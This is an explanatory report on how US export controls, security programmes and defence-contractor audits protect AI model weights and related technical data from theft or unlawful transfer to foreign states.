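# How Security Programmes and Export Controls Protect AI Model Weights and Technical Data from Theft by States

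## What is protected, from whom, and under which rules

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model without its developer, so the weights of a leading model, and the technical data behind it, are a target for state actors, meaning governments' intelligence and military services and the groups that work for them. A state actor can steal the files, for instance by breaking into a network or recruiting an employee. The company can also transfer them unlawfully, perhaps without realising it, by sending them to a country or showing them to a person not allowed to have them. Security programmes deal mainly with theft, while export controls deal mainly with unlawful transfer. Both depend on knowing who can access which data.

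Most of the law on this subject comes from the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and information that also have military uses. BIS added the weights of certain advanced closed models to its control list in January 2025 and removed them in November 2026. Weights now depend for protection largely on developers' own programmes and on government orders to individual companies.

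### Weights as a file

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous quantity of text until those predictions are good, which takes large clusters of chips and a great deal of money. The trained model is a list of numbers, the weights, in a fixed order, and a comparatively short program that puts each number in its place.

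Copying that list costs almost nothing, and the copy gives the same answers as the original. The developer still has its own file, so it may not notice the copy, and it cannot recall it or disable it remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security first controlled weights in its January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule warned that if a company renting out computing power helped a customer from outside a listed group of countries train an advanced model, there was a substantial risk that the weights would go abroad "due to their digital nature".

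Developers of closed models rarely disclose how large their models are, so size has to be estimated from an open model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) ranked it first among open models by parameter count. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means 2.8 trillion weights. The file would be 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, or 5.6 terabytes at two bytes, a common format in training. The real file is probably smaller than either, since SemiAnalysis lists the model as using MXFP4, which takes roughly half a byte per number.

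Any of these versions would fit on a single large consumer hard drive. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the two-byte version would take a little more than twelve hours to copy and the one-byte version about six. Anyone watching the network should be able to see a transfer of that size, but a company that moves models between its own data centres routinely sends files this large.

### The technical data behind the weights

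Technical data is the information that someone needs in order to design, build or use a controlled item. The dual-use rules call the same thing "technology", a word so broad in ordinary use that "technical data" is the safer name under either set of rules. An AI developer holds several kinds that are worth stealing:

- training code, including the software that keeps thousands of chips working on one model;
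- algorithmic methods, such as the choice and order of training data, the settings of a successful run, and the record of what failed;
- chip designs, where the developer designs its own processors;
- cluster designs, which cover how the chips connect and how the building powers and cools them.

Stolen weights give the thief one finished model immediately, but their value falls as newer models appear. A stolen training method takes longer to use, because the thief still needs data, chips and months of work, but he can apply it to every model he trains afterwards. A stolen chip design takes longer still to use, and is useful only to a state with access to a factory that can make the chip.

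Protection also depends on the form of the data. Nobody can memorise 2.8 trillion numbers, but an engineer can explain the idea behind a training run over the telephone, so measures that catch a multi-terabyte download will do little to protect a method that fits on two pages. Berkeley Lab's *technical data technology*, a guidance page from a US national laboratory, counts spoken communication and visual inspection among the forms of technical data, alongside drawings and computer-aided design files. It adds that consulting or skills training may also transfer the data.

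### Export, release and foreign persons

Several words in export law have a wider meaning than in everyday speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. An engineer in Ohio who e-mails a controlled drawing to a supplier in Germany has exported it, and so has a colleague who flies to Munich with the drawing on a laptop. Sending the item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, as when the German supplier forwards the drawing to its plant in Brazil. US rules still apply to the re-export, even though no American takes part.

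A release occurs when a foreign person learns controlled technical data by inspecting an item or through a spoken or written exchange. For example, a release occurs if a foreign visitor on a factory tour can read controlled process settings off a screen, but not if the visitor sees only the outside of a locked cabinet. East Tennessee State University's *Deemed Exports* lists laboratory tours, telephone calls and the sharing of computer files among the situations its staff should watch for.

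A release inside the United States counts as a deemed export, meaning an export to the recipient's own country. If a manager in California gives a Chinese engineer on a temporary work visa access to controlled source code, that is legally an export to China. The dual-use rules on deemed exports cover technical data and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software.

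All of this depends on who counts as a foreign person. The defence definition is in *Foreign person* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. It covers every individual who is neither a lawful permanent resident nor a "protected individual", a category that includes citizens and recognised refugees. A French researcher on a temporary visa is a foreign person, but once she becomes a permanent resident, her colleagues can show her controlled files without an export licence. For organisations, the definition depends on whether they are incorporated or organised to do business in the United States. On that wording, a Delaware subsidiary of a foreign group is not itself a foreign person, although many of its employees may be.

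The dual-use and defence rules differ in how they treat people who have held more than one nationality. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the dual-use rules consider only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while under the defence rules a release counts as an export to every country whose citizenship the person holds or has ever held. An engineer who was born in China and is now solely a Canadian citizen is Canadian for dual-use purposes and both Canadian and Chinese for defence purposes. A company that handles both kinds of data therefore has to record its employees' past citizenships as well as their current ones.

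Using a system remotely differs from receiving it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's long-standing advice that a company which only provides computing capacity ships no goods, software or technical data to the user, and so falls outside the dual-use rules. By the same reasoning, a customer who types questions into a model receives text, not weights. BIS departed from that advice for large-scale remote use of advanced chips in its rule of November 2026. BIS considered separate questions about encrypted files and stolen files between 2016 and 2020.

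### The EAR and the ITAR

The defence rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), run by the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. They cover the weapons, military equipment and services on the US Munitions List, as well as related technical data, which the eCFR's *Technical data* defines as information required for anything from the design of a defence article to its repair. An engineer who puts missile drawings into a training set is handling ITAR technical data, even if the model being trained is a general-purpose language model and not a weapon.

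The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and, in principle, most ordinary goods. According to BIS, they apply to every item in the United States and every US-origin item anywhere in the world, except those that another agency exclusively controls and some others. They also apply to foreign-made items with enough controlled US content (usually more than 25 per cent by value, or 10 per cent for the most heavily restricted destinations) and to certain products that foreign factories make with US technical data or equipment.

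Whether a company needs a licence for an item subject to the EAR depends on the item's classification, destination, recipient and intended use. The company classifies the item first. Items on the Commerce Control List have an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the rest are labelled EAR99. Rules on AI often refer to Country Group D:5, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

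In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to control the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. A companion provision extended the control to weights that a developer trained abroad on listed US chips. Both were still in the published regulations in August 2026, although BIS had announced the rescission in May 2025 and nobody had ever enforced the January rule, according to the bureau's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The November rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", for what earlier rules called "AI", because an executive order changed the term. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates the removal of 4E091 and its companion to 19 November 2026.

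Technical data for advanced AI chips is still on the control list, so a developer may need a licence before it shows a chip drawing to a foreign engineer. The list has no entry for model weights, however, so the developer needs no weights-specific licence unless BIS has told it by letter that it does.

### Published information

Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public. Under the EAR, unclassified technical data or software counts as published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. The eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* sets out a parallel exclusion in the ITAR for information in the public domain.

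Openly released weights fall outside the controls because a licence to send a model to one country would have no purpose once anyone can download it and pass it on. ECCN 4E091 likewise covered only closed models. A developer could therefore lawfully publish weights that might have needed a licence to send to even one recipient if they had been kept secret.

BIS has limited the exclusion case by case. Published encryption software stays under the EAR unless it meets further conditions. Files on the internet that are ready to load into a machine tool and produce a firearm frame also stay under the EAR. The structure of the rules would allow a similar exception for some kinds of model weights, but BIS has not made one.

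The EAR also exclude the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. Once a company decides to keep the results proprietary, they can come under the EAR. A developer that keeps a new training method secret therefore has to ask whether the method is subject to the EAR and how to classify it, while a developer that discovers the same method and writes it up for a conference does not.

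### Security programmes and audits

A security programme is the set of measures a company uses to keep its data from people who should not have it. Access control limits which people and machines may read the weights, using strong log-ins and narrow permissions. Encryption makes a copied file useless without the key, but the weights usually have to be in readable form while the model runs, so an attacker who reaches the running system may be able to copy them there. Monitoring means recording who opened or moved what, and having someone review the unusual cases. Personnel vetting means checking staff before and during employment, because a state actor may find it easier to recruit an engineer than to defeat the encryption. Incident response is the plan for when these measures fail, including who can cut off access and whom the company must notify. A company needs more or less of each measure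 depending on the attacker, and RAND, a US research organisation, has published a five-level scale on that basis.

An audit compares what an organisation does with a written standard. The auditor asks for evidence (access lists, logs, training records), tests a sample of it, interviews the people responsible and reports the gaps. The organisation's own staff can do this, or an accredited outside firm (a third-party assessor) can do it and attest to the result. An export audit uses similar methods to check whether the organisation classified its data correctly, which foreign persons could open it, and whether a licence covered each of them. Both kinds of audit examine only samples from a limited period, so a clean result does not prove that nobody has stolen anything.

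### Where the two tests meet

Security programmes and export controls use many of the same records, such as the list of who can open a chip design and the log of who did. But vetting assesses whether a person is trustworthy, while export status depends on citizenship and residence. A US citizen who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service needs no export licence to see the files, while a loyal colleague on a temporary visa may need one.

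A company can therefore pass one test and fail the other. For example, a US firm might employ an engineer from China, on a temporary visa, to work on a controlled chip design. In the table, "licensed" means the firm holds the licence her access requires.

| Case | What happens at the firm | Export test | Security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed and secure | She works within the terms of the licence, on an encrypted system that records every access | Pass | Pass |
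| Licensed but insecure | Her access is lawful, but the design sits on a server with a shared password and a state actor copies it | Pass, as regards her access | Fail |
| Unlicensed but secure | No outsider can get in and she misuses nothing, but the firm never applied for the licence | Fail | Pass |
| Neither | The firm never applied, and anyone with the shared password can copy the design | Fail | Fail |

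## 2016 to 2020: how export law came to treat encrypted and stolen data

### The problem with cloud storage

A company that rents storage from a cloud provider often does not know which country its files are in. The provider may keep a backup copy in Ireland, or route an e-mail between two California offices through a server in Canada. US law counts any transmission out of the United States as an export, so on a literal reading the company exports its data each time, even if nobody abroad opens the file. Mondaq's *Submitting a Voluntary Disclosure to Directorate of Defense Trade Controls*, a guide for companies, warns that uploading controlled information to a cloud server could be an export.

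The cloud provider's service fell outside the EAR under BIS's advice on computing capacity. Learn Export Compliance's *Navigating the Export Implications of Cloud Computing* compares the provider to a telephone company, which is not responsible for what its callers say. The customer remained responsible for the data, although it had little control over where the provider stored it.

In June 2015 the Commerce and State Departments proposed to solve this with encryption. State proposed in the Federal Register (2015) that sending unclassified technical data abroad would not be an export if the sender had secured it well enough to keep foreign persons out. BIS adopted its version a year later, at 15 CFR 734.18(a)(5), and it took effect on 1 September 2016. State delayed its own version, and the ITAR provision at 22 CFR 120.54 did not take effect until 25 March 2020. In the meantime, State told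 exporters not to rely on the EAR provision for ITAR data. For about three and a half years, a company could keep encrypted drawings of a dual-use machine tool on an Irish server without exporting them, but had no such assurance for encrypted drawings of a missile.

### The conditions for encrypted data

Both provisions exclude sending, taking and storing encrypted data from the definition of an export, so a company that meets the conditions does not need to apply for a licence. The State Department confirmed that this includes carrying an encrypted drive across a border by hand. The data must be unclassified, and the company must meet conditions on the method and strength of encryption and on where the file ends up.

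The data must be encrypted end to end, from the originator to the intended recipient, who may be the same person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first proposed that nobody should decrypt it at any point in between. Companies objected that their own systems routinely decrypt and re-encrypt traffic, for instance to scan it for viruses. BIS's final rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), therefore allowed data to be readable inside the originator's "security boundary" and inside the recipient's, but not between them.

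Each boundary has to lie within a single country, so a company with offices in Texas and Munich cannot treat its whole internal network as one boundary. It has to encrypt a file before the file crosses the border, even if the file moves only between two machines of the same cloud service. No third party may receive the means of decryption. A customer that lets its cloud provider hold a usable key therefore appears to fail the condition, whether or not the provider uses the key.

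**Cryptographic strength.** BIS measures encryption against FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption hardware and software, and guidance on managing keys from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some companies wanted BIS to accept any "commercially reasonable" method. BIS refused, but it allows other methods that are at least as effective, and makes the exporter responsible for ensuring that they are. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019) allows alternatives to FIPS 140-2 that provide at least 128 bits of security strength, which means an attacker trying every key would face about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. State turned down a request to accept tokenisation, which replaces pieces of a document with random tokens, because NIST had no standard for tokenisation that State could use to set a minimum.

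**Excluded countries.** Under the EAR, a company may not intentionally store the encrypted data in a Country Group D:5 country. The 2016 text listed Russia separately. The current text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, refers only to the group, which now includes Russia. Data passing through such a country over the internet does not count as stored there.

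The ITAR use their own list of proscribed countries, plus Russia. They also forbid a company to intentionally send the encrypted data to a person in one of those countries, and the exclusion does not cover data sent from one. In State's example, a server in Russia may briefly hold an e-mail on its way elsewhere, but a mail server there may not store messages for the long term. Several companies asked State to accept a cloud provider's contractual promise as sufficient protection. State declined and said it would review possible violations case by case. The customer therefore has reason to check where the provider's servers are as well as what the contract promises.

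The ITAR also require the intended recipient to be the originator, a US person in the United States, or someone authorised to receive the data.

State added a warning with no equivalent in BIS's rule. If a foreign intelligence service collects the encrypted file in transit, that is not an export. But if someone without authorisation decrypts the data, State considers that the sender never secured it end to end and that the original transmission was an export. Intelligence services can store encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it later. Read literally, State's position means that a transmission that met every technical condition in 2020 could become an unlicensed export years later, through no act of the sender. It is unclear how State would enforce this against a careful company.

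### Keys and passwords

Once encrypted files can be sent abroad, export rules have to control whatever is used to open them. Both sets of rules call this "access information" and give decryption keys, network access codes and passwords as examples.

BIS originally proposed to treat handing over a key as an export. Companies pointed out that keys might then become controlled items themselves, which would complicate the systems that store and distribute them. Under the final rule, 15 CFR 734.19, a person needs the same authorisation to transfer a key as to transfer the data it unlocks, but only if that person has "knowledge" that the transfer would result in an unlicensed release. According to a note published in the Federal Register (2023), software in this context includes object code, which the ordinary deemed-export rule excludes.

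Companies asked the State Department for the same knowledge requirement, but it refused. Under the ITAR, a foreign person must be authorised to see the data before anyone gives that person a key that could open it. Suppose an administrator in Virginia gives a foreign contractor the password to a server that she believes holds only marketing files, but a colleague has saved controlled drawings there. She has probably not breached section 734.19 if the drawings are dual-use. If they are ITAR technical data, she violated the rules by giving him the password, even if he never logs in. If he opens the drawings, that may be a further violation.

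The contractor faces a stricter rule under the EAR than she does. The Bureau of Industry and Security set no knowledge requirement for the person who uses access information, so someone who uses a password to transfer controlled data to himself without the required licence is liable even if he did not know the data was controlled.

### Potential and actual access

In most companies, far more people can open a file than ever do. A foreign systems administrator may have rights over every folder on a server for years without looking inside any of them. If being able to open the files counted as an export, the company would need a licence as soon as it gave her the account.

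The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected that view in 2016, writing that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because such access does not reveal anything.

The State Department took longer to reach the same position. According to *Export Control Reform Offers Revisions to Key Terms*, by the law firm Akin Gump, the older view that theoretical access to data counted as a release had shaped licensing and disclosure decisions under the ITAR for more than a decade. In its June interim rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2016), State said that an export occurs if a foreign person who has been given physical access to data views or accesses it. Akin Gump observed that this neither reinforced the older view nor clearly abandoned it. In its final rule that September, State explicitly confirmed that potential access is not a release. Steptoe's *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of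 Export, Re-Export, Retransfer* called this a notable change in a long-standing interpretation.

If the administrator does open the drawings, State regards whoever gave her the access as the exporter. A company that relies on the distinction between potential and actual access therefore needs logs of who opened which files, because without them it cannot easily show that the access went unused. Passwords are a partial exception under the ITAR, because giving a foreign person a password that opens controlled data requires prior authorisation even if nobody uses it.

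The distinction also applies only to releases. Sending an unencrypted file from the United States to a server in Ireland is an export even if nobody reads it, which is why companies needed a separate provision for encrypted data. That provision has a stricter test. BIS explained that its end-to-end condition requires that no third party has "the ability to access the data in clear text". A foreign administrator's unused ability to read a file is therefore not an export when the server is in Ohio, but it can disqualify the company from the encryption provision when the server is in Ireland.

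### If a state actor steals the data, has the victim exported it?

Before 2016, lawyers disagreed about whether the victim of a hack had exported the stolen data. In a 2013 exchange on Export Law Blog, a reader compared the victim to the owner of a stolen gun, who is not an exporter because the thief is the one who takes the gun abroad. Clif Burns, who wrote the blog, answered that in many of these cases the data had undoubtedly been exported, and that the companies had usually filed voluntary disclosures with the State and Commerce Departments. He noted that criminal prosecution required intent to export.

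Since 2016, the EAR rule at 15 CFR 734.15(b) has placed the licence requirement on whoever causes a release, through access information or otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that when a database is hacked, the hacker is responsible for the theft and the "unwitting victim" is not. It reasoned that a company that puts a design into a database does not cause someone else to take it out, just as a company that lawfully exports a machine does not cause a later owner to re-export it.

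BIS also said that the company would be liable if it conspired with the thief, if it put the data into the database knowing that the thief would later take it without a licence, or if it gave someone a password knowing that an unlicensed release would follow. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which the government can infer from a person's conscious disregard of known facts. This definition suggests that a company that keeps saving new chip designs on a server after learning that intruders control it could have difficulty calling itself unwitting, although BIS did not give this example.

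A negligent company, such as one with weak passwords and no monitoring, seems to keep its protection under the EAR, provided it did not know its data would be stolen. BIS did not make its statement about hacking victims conditional on good security, and the deemed-export rules set no minimum standard for a company's servers inside the United States. Some companies have security duties from other sources, such as the standards in Defense Department contracts.

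The State Department has not published an equivalent of BIS's statement, so the position under the ITAR is less certain. ExportComplianceManager (2023), a trade magazine, advised hacked companies that they would not be criminally liable for a theft they had not authorised, but that the loss of unencrypted technical data might still count as a controlled event and they should consider telling State. State has said it will assess civil responsibility for any unauthorised release by the "relative culpability" of everyone involved, so it could treat a careless company more severely than a careful one.

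Negligence matters most under the ITAR when the data is already abroad. One exemption lets US persons, and some of their authorised foreign employees, take technical data overseas without a separate licence, but only with sufficient security precautions. The Department of State listed encryption, secure network connections, passwords and firewalls as examples. If a thief takes an engineer's unprotected laptop from a hotel room in Warsaw, State could say that the exemption never applied and that her employer exported the data without authorisation when she took it abroad.

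### Disclosure and penalties

A company that discovers a theft has to decide whether to report it. Baker McKenzie's *How Cyber Incidents Give Rise to Export Control Issues* recommends including that question in the incident response plan, especially where the data may reach a prohibited country or organisation.

Disclosing an ITAR violation is usually voluntary, but State strongly encourages companies to do so immediately after discovering one, according to Baker McKenzie's *DDTC Issues New FAQs on ITAR Violations, Disclosures, Debarments, Rescissions, and Reinstatements*. The company can send a short notice first and has 60 days to complete the disclosure. Disclosure is mandatory for violations that involve countries under a US arms embargo. Because China is one of them, a theft by a Chinese intelligence service could trigger the duty, if State regards the loss as a violation. The victim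 often does not know at first who the thief was, so a company that waits for certainty may report late.

The EAR also have a voluntary disclosure procedure, and disclosure counts in a company's favour when BIS sets a penalty. In September 2024 BIS amended its penalty guidelines so that deliberately not disclosing a significant apparent violation counts against the company. Failing to report a theft does not make the victim an exporter under the EAR, but it can lead to a higher penalty if the investigation finds that the company committed a violation of its own, such as giving an unlicensed employee access to the same files.

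State can impose a civil penalty of up to $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation of the ITAR, according to the compliance consultancy website ITAR Consultant. The maximum under the EAR is $374,474, an amount set in January 2025, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations of either set of rules can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

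ITAR Consultant gives the example of a company that makes 500 unlicensed disclosures over three years. Each disclosure counts as a violation, so at the fixed amount per violation the maximum penalty would be about $636 million. Actual penalties are far lower: GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the State Department had brought 16 civil enforcement actions for ITAR violations over the period it reviewed, with fines of between $100,000 and $41 million a year.

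### Applying the encryption provisions to model weights

Neither BIS nor State has explained how these provisions apply to model weights, so the rest of this section is inferred from the text of the provisions. The EAR provision covers both technical data and software, so it applies the same way whichever category weights fall into. BIS did not address that classification until its January 2025 rule. The provision matters only when a developer would otherwise need a licence, for example because BIS has sent it a letter or because the model contains ITAR technical data.

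Encrypted weights in storage or in transit are like any other encrypted file, but they have to be decrypted when the model runs, because methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model. A server that answers users' questions around the clock may therefore hold readable weights in memory for weeks.

| Stage, in a permitted foreign country | EAR provision | ITAR provision |
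|---|---|---|
| Encrypted copy in storage, key kept in the United States | Covered | Covered |
| Encrypted transfer to the developer's own data centre | Covered | Covered, if the recipient is an eligible person |
| Model running on the developer's own servers | Unclear | Not covered |
| Model running on rented servers that the provider can inspect | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Model running on rented servers with confidential computing | Unclear, but a stronger case | Not covered |

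Under the ITAR, the Department of State's definition of a release includes any use of a key that leaves technical data unencrypted outside the United States, even if a US person does it. The developer would therefore need a licence or an exemption before loading the model to run it there.

The EAR have no such sentence. A developer could argue that it sent the weights lawfully, in encrypted form, to its own data centre in Norway, and that no foreign person has seen them since. But the provision covers sending, taking and storing, and does not mention use. BIS could reply that weights readable in the server's memory are no longer encrypted data in storage, and that the developer has put a working model abroad, which is what a licence requirement for weights would be meant to control. The second reading seems safer for a developer to assume, and it would be sensible to ask BIS before relying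 on the first.

Renting servers adds a third party, the cloud provider. An administrator who controls the machine can ordinarily read its memory, so the provider can see the weights in clear text. The transfer then fails the end-to-end condition and may lose its protection.

Confidential computing is meant to remove the provider's ability to decrypt the weights. The processor keeps a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read, and produces a signed statement of what software is running there. The developer's key server checks this statement before sending the key to the protected area. If the hardware works as designed, the provider never has the means of decryption, and in this respect a rented server is more like one the developer owns. But the weights are still readable inside a chip in a foreign country, so the question of use under the EAR remains open and the answer under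 the ITAR does not change.

The hardware also has to withstand attacks by anyone who has physical possession of it. A state actor that can enter the building may be able to attack the chip directly, and meeting the legal conditions does not show that the chip would resist. If the attack succeeded, the EAR would probably treat the attacker as having caused the release, but the developer would still have lost the weights.

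## 2017 to 2026: how defence contractors' protection of technical data came to be audited

Export rules set no minimum security standard for a company's servers inside the United States, but Defense Department contracts do. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold the department's export-controlled technical data have had to meet a standard with 110 requirements. For years, hardly anyone outside these companies checked whether they complied. The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to bring in outside assessors, but in July 2026 it suspended the outside assessments, four months before they were due to start.

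### How export-controlled data brings in a security standard

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. Export-controlled data is one of its categories.

CUI must also be information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The definition excludes information in a company's own systems that neither came from an agency nor was produced for one. A missile drawing that the Army sends to a machine shop is therefore CUI as well as ITAR technical data. A commercial chip design may need an export licence, but it is not CUI because the company drew it for its own customers. The weights of a commercial AI model are not CUI for the same reason, but weights that a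 developer trained for the Army on controlled drawings probably would be.

The contractor's duties come from a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 (DFARS 7012), in the Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The clause requires a contractor to implement the NIST SP 800-171 standard and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. According to *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications*, from the Defense Department information centre CSIAC, the contractor must also preserve incident data for 90 days and hand over any malicious software. A cloud provider that stores the data must meet FedRAMP Moderate, a federal cloud standard, or its equivalent. Certain subcontractors take on the same duties, so the clause can apply to a small firm that heat-treats one part and receives a drawing from an aircraft manufacturer.

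### The 110 requirements and the score

NIST wrote SP 800-171 for the computer systems of organisations outside the federal government. The second revision, which the Department of Defense still uses, covers areas such as log-ins, staff training, physical access, the repair of software flaws and the review of logs. Assessors divide its 110 requirements into 320 objectives. For example, the requirement for multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) has four objectives. The assessor confirms that the company has identified its administrator accounts, that those accounts need a second factor to log in both at the machine and over the network, and that ordinary accounts need one to log in over the network.

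The department turns the result into a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how serious the gap is. Many deductions are larger than one point, so a company that has met none of the requirements scores −203. The assessor cannot give a score unless the company has a system security plan, which describes its systems and how it meets each requirement.

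### Why self-assessment failed

At first the department relied largely on what contractors promised in their contracts. According to GAO, the department's Inspector General found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. An interim rule, dated to September 2020 by a later Federal Register notice (2024), then required companies to assess themselves and post their scores in a department database.

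The scores could be badly wrong. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, posted a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142. The company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The Justice Department gave this account in March 2025, when it announced that MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

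A company can also overrate its own security unintentionally. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit body that accredits CMMC assessors, has to meet SP 800-171 itself. It told the department that its self-assessments had been less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. It also said that IT staff have a conflict of interest when they report gaps, because they know managers may blame them for those gaps.

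### CMMC's levels and timetable

Congress ordered the department to develop a common cybersecurity framework for its contractors, and the department established CMMC in 2020. Companies objected to the complexity and cost of the first version, which had five levels. The department cut these to three in 2021, completed the main rule in October 2024 and began putting CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025. The dates in the table are from MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, and the rest is from GAO.

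| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses it | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 | The company, every year | November 2025 |
| 2, self-assessed | CUI unrelated to defence | 110 | The company, every three years | November 2025 |
| 2, certified | Defence-related CUI | 110 | A third-party assessor, every three years | November 2026 (suspended) |
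| 3 | Critical CUI | 110, plus 24 aimed at state actors and similar attackers | A Defense Department team, every three years | 2027 (suspended) |

The machine shop would normally fall in the third row because of the Army's missile drawing. At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies.

A company can pass a Level 2 assessment conditionally with 88 points out of 110 if almost all the remaining gaps are one-point items. It then has 180 days to close them.

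### What has applied since November 2026

Third-party certification was to become a general requirement for defence-related CUI on 10 November 2026, in the second phase of the timetable. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended that phase and all later ones on 13 July. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) argued that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work. The department also set up a task force to review the scheme within 60 days.

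The suspension was still in force when Congress held a hearing on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Contractors therefore remain under the rules of the first phase. They assess themselves at Level 1 or 2, post the results and affirm them every year, and they must still comply with DFARS 7012. The department also inspects selected companies itself.

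*DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026), a July alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, advised that contracting officers could still demand a third-party assessment in particular cases. But under the Department of War's *About CMMC*, the programme may now require only self-assessments, and a memo of 3 September directed contracting officers to remove third-party requirements. A contractor whose existing contract contains such a requirement must meet it until the contracting officer modifies the contract. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity Certification*, this should happen before the next option period or at the next scheduled administrative change.

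The contracting rules still contain the original end date of 10 November 2028. From then, the CMMC clause goes into every contract that involves CUI or non-public contract information on the contractor's systems, according to the rule text quoted in *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028*, a blog post by Hive Systems, which sells practice assessments. The clause's requirements will depend on the review.

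The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the scheme should rely less on checks at a single point in time. In July she had committed to publishing the task force's report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). A witness at the November hearing said clearer marking of CUI was expected to do the most to reduce the number of companies bearing these costs.

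Large contractors can still require certification from their suppliers. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm that has an interest in the results. Only 23.3 per cent of the prime contractors surveyed were relaxing the second-phase requirements for their subcontractors, and 39.5 per cent had not decided. About 78 per cent of all respondents had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards certification.

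### Penalties for false security claims

Without routine outside assessments, the main deterrent to a false score is the False Claims Act, a federal law against false claims for government money. A contractor that knowingly submits a false certification can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees, who may be the only people who know that the posted score is wrong, can bring a case themselves and share in the recovery.

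Fuentes and colleagues argue that the suspension increases a contractor's legal risk, because the contractor can no longer get a third party's record of its compliance and must rely on its own assessment and an executive's signature. They cite the $4.6 million settlement and an $875,000 settlement with Georgia Tech's research corporation in September 2025. In the Georgia Tech case, the Justice Department alleged that a university laboratory doing defence work had gone without antivirus software, and that the university's reported score of 98 did not describe any system that held the data.

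On 3 November 2026, during the suspension, the Justice Department announced a larger settlement, under which ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace would pay $13 million over contracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that the companies kept engineering documents with a cloud provider for about 20 months without making sure that the provider met the required standard. It also alleged that they lacked system security plans for much of the period from January 2018 to October 2024. It did not allege that anyone had broken in or taken anything.

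These cases punish false statements, so they give companies a reason to report their scores honestly. They do less to make companies secure, because a contractor that truthfully reports a score of 40 has not lied, though it may be in breach of its contract. The cases also take a long time. In ILC's case, nearly nine years passed between the start of the alleged conduct and the settlement.

### Boeing and the auditors in export settlements

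When a company breaks export rules, the State Department can also bring in outside auditors through a consent agreement, a settlement in which the company pays a penalty and accepts supervision for a fixed period.

Boeing signed a consent agreement in February 2024, after the State Department alleged 199 violations of the ITAR, all of which Boeing had disclosed voluntarily. In some of the alleged violations, three employees at Boeing sites in China downloaded ITAR technical data from a company repository between 2013 and 2017. They were employees using Boeing's own systems, so a security team looking for intruders could easily have missed them. Checking each user's nationality and location against each file's export status should have stopped the downloads.

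Boeing agreed to a penalty of $51 million. The State Department suspended $24 million of it on condition that Boeing spent the money on improving compliance. The three-year agreement required Boeing to engage a special compliance officer from outside the company to oversee it for at least the first two years, and to pay for two external audits of its ITAR compliance programme.

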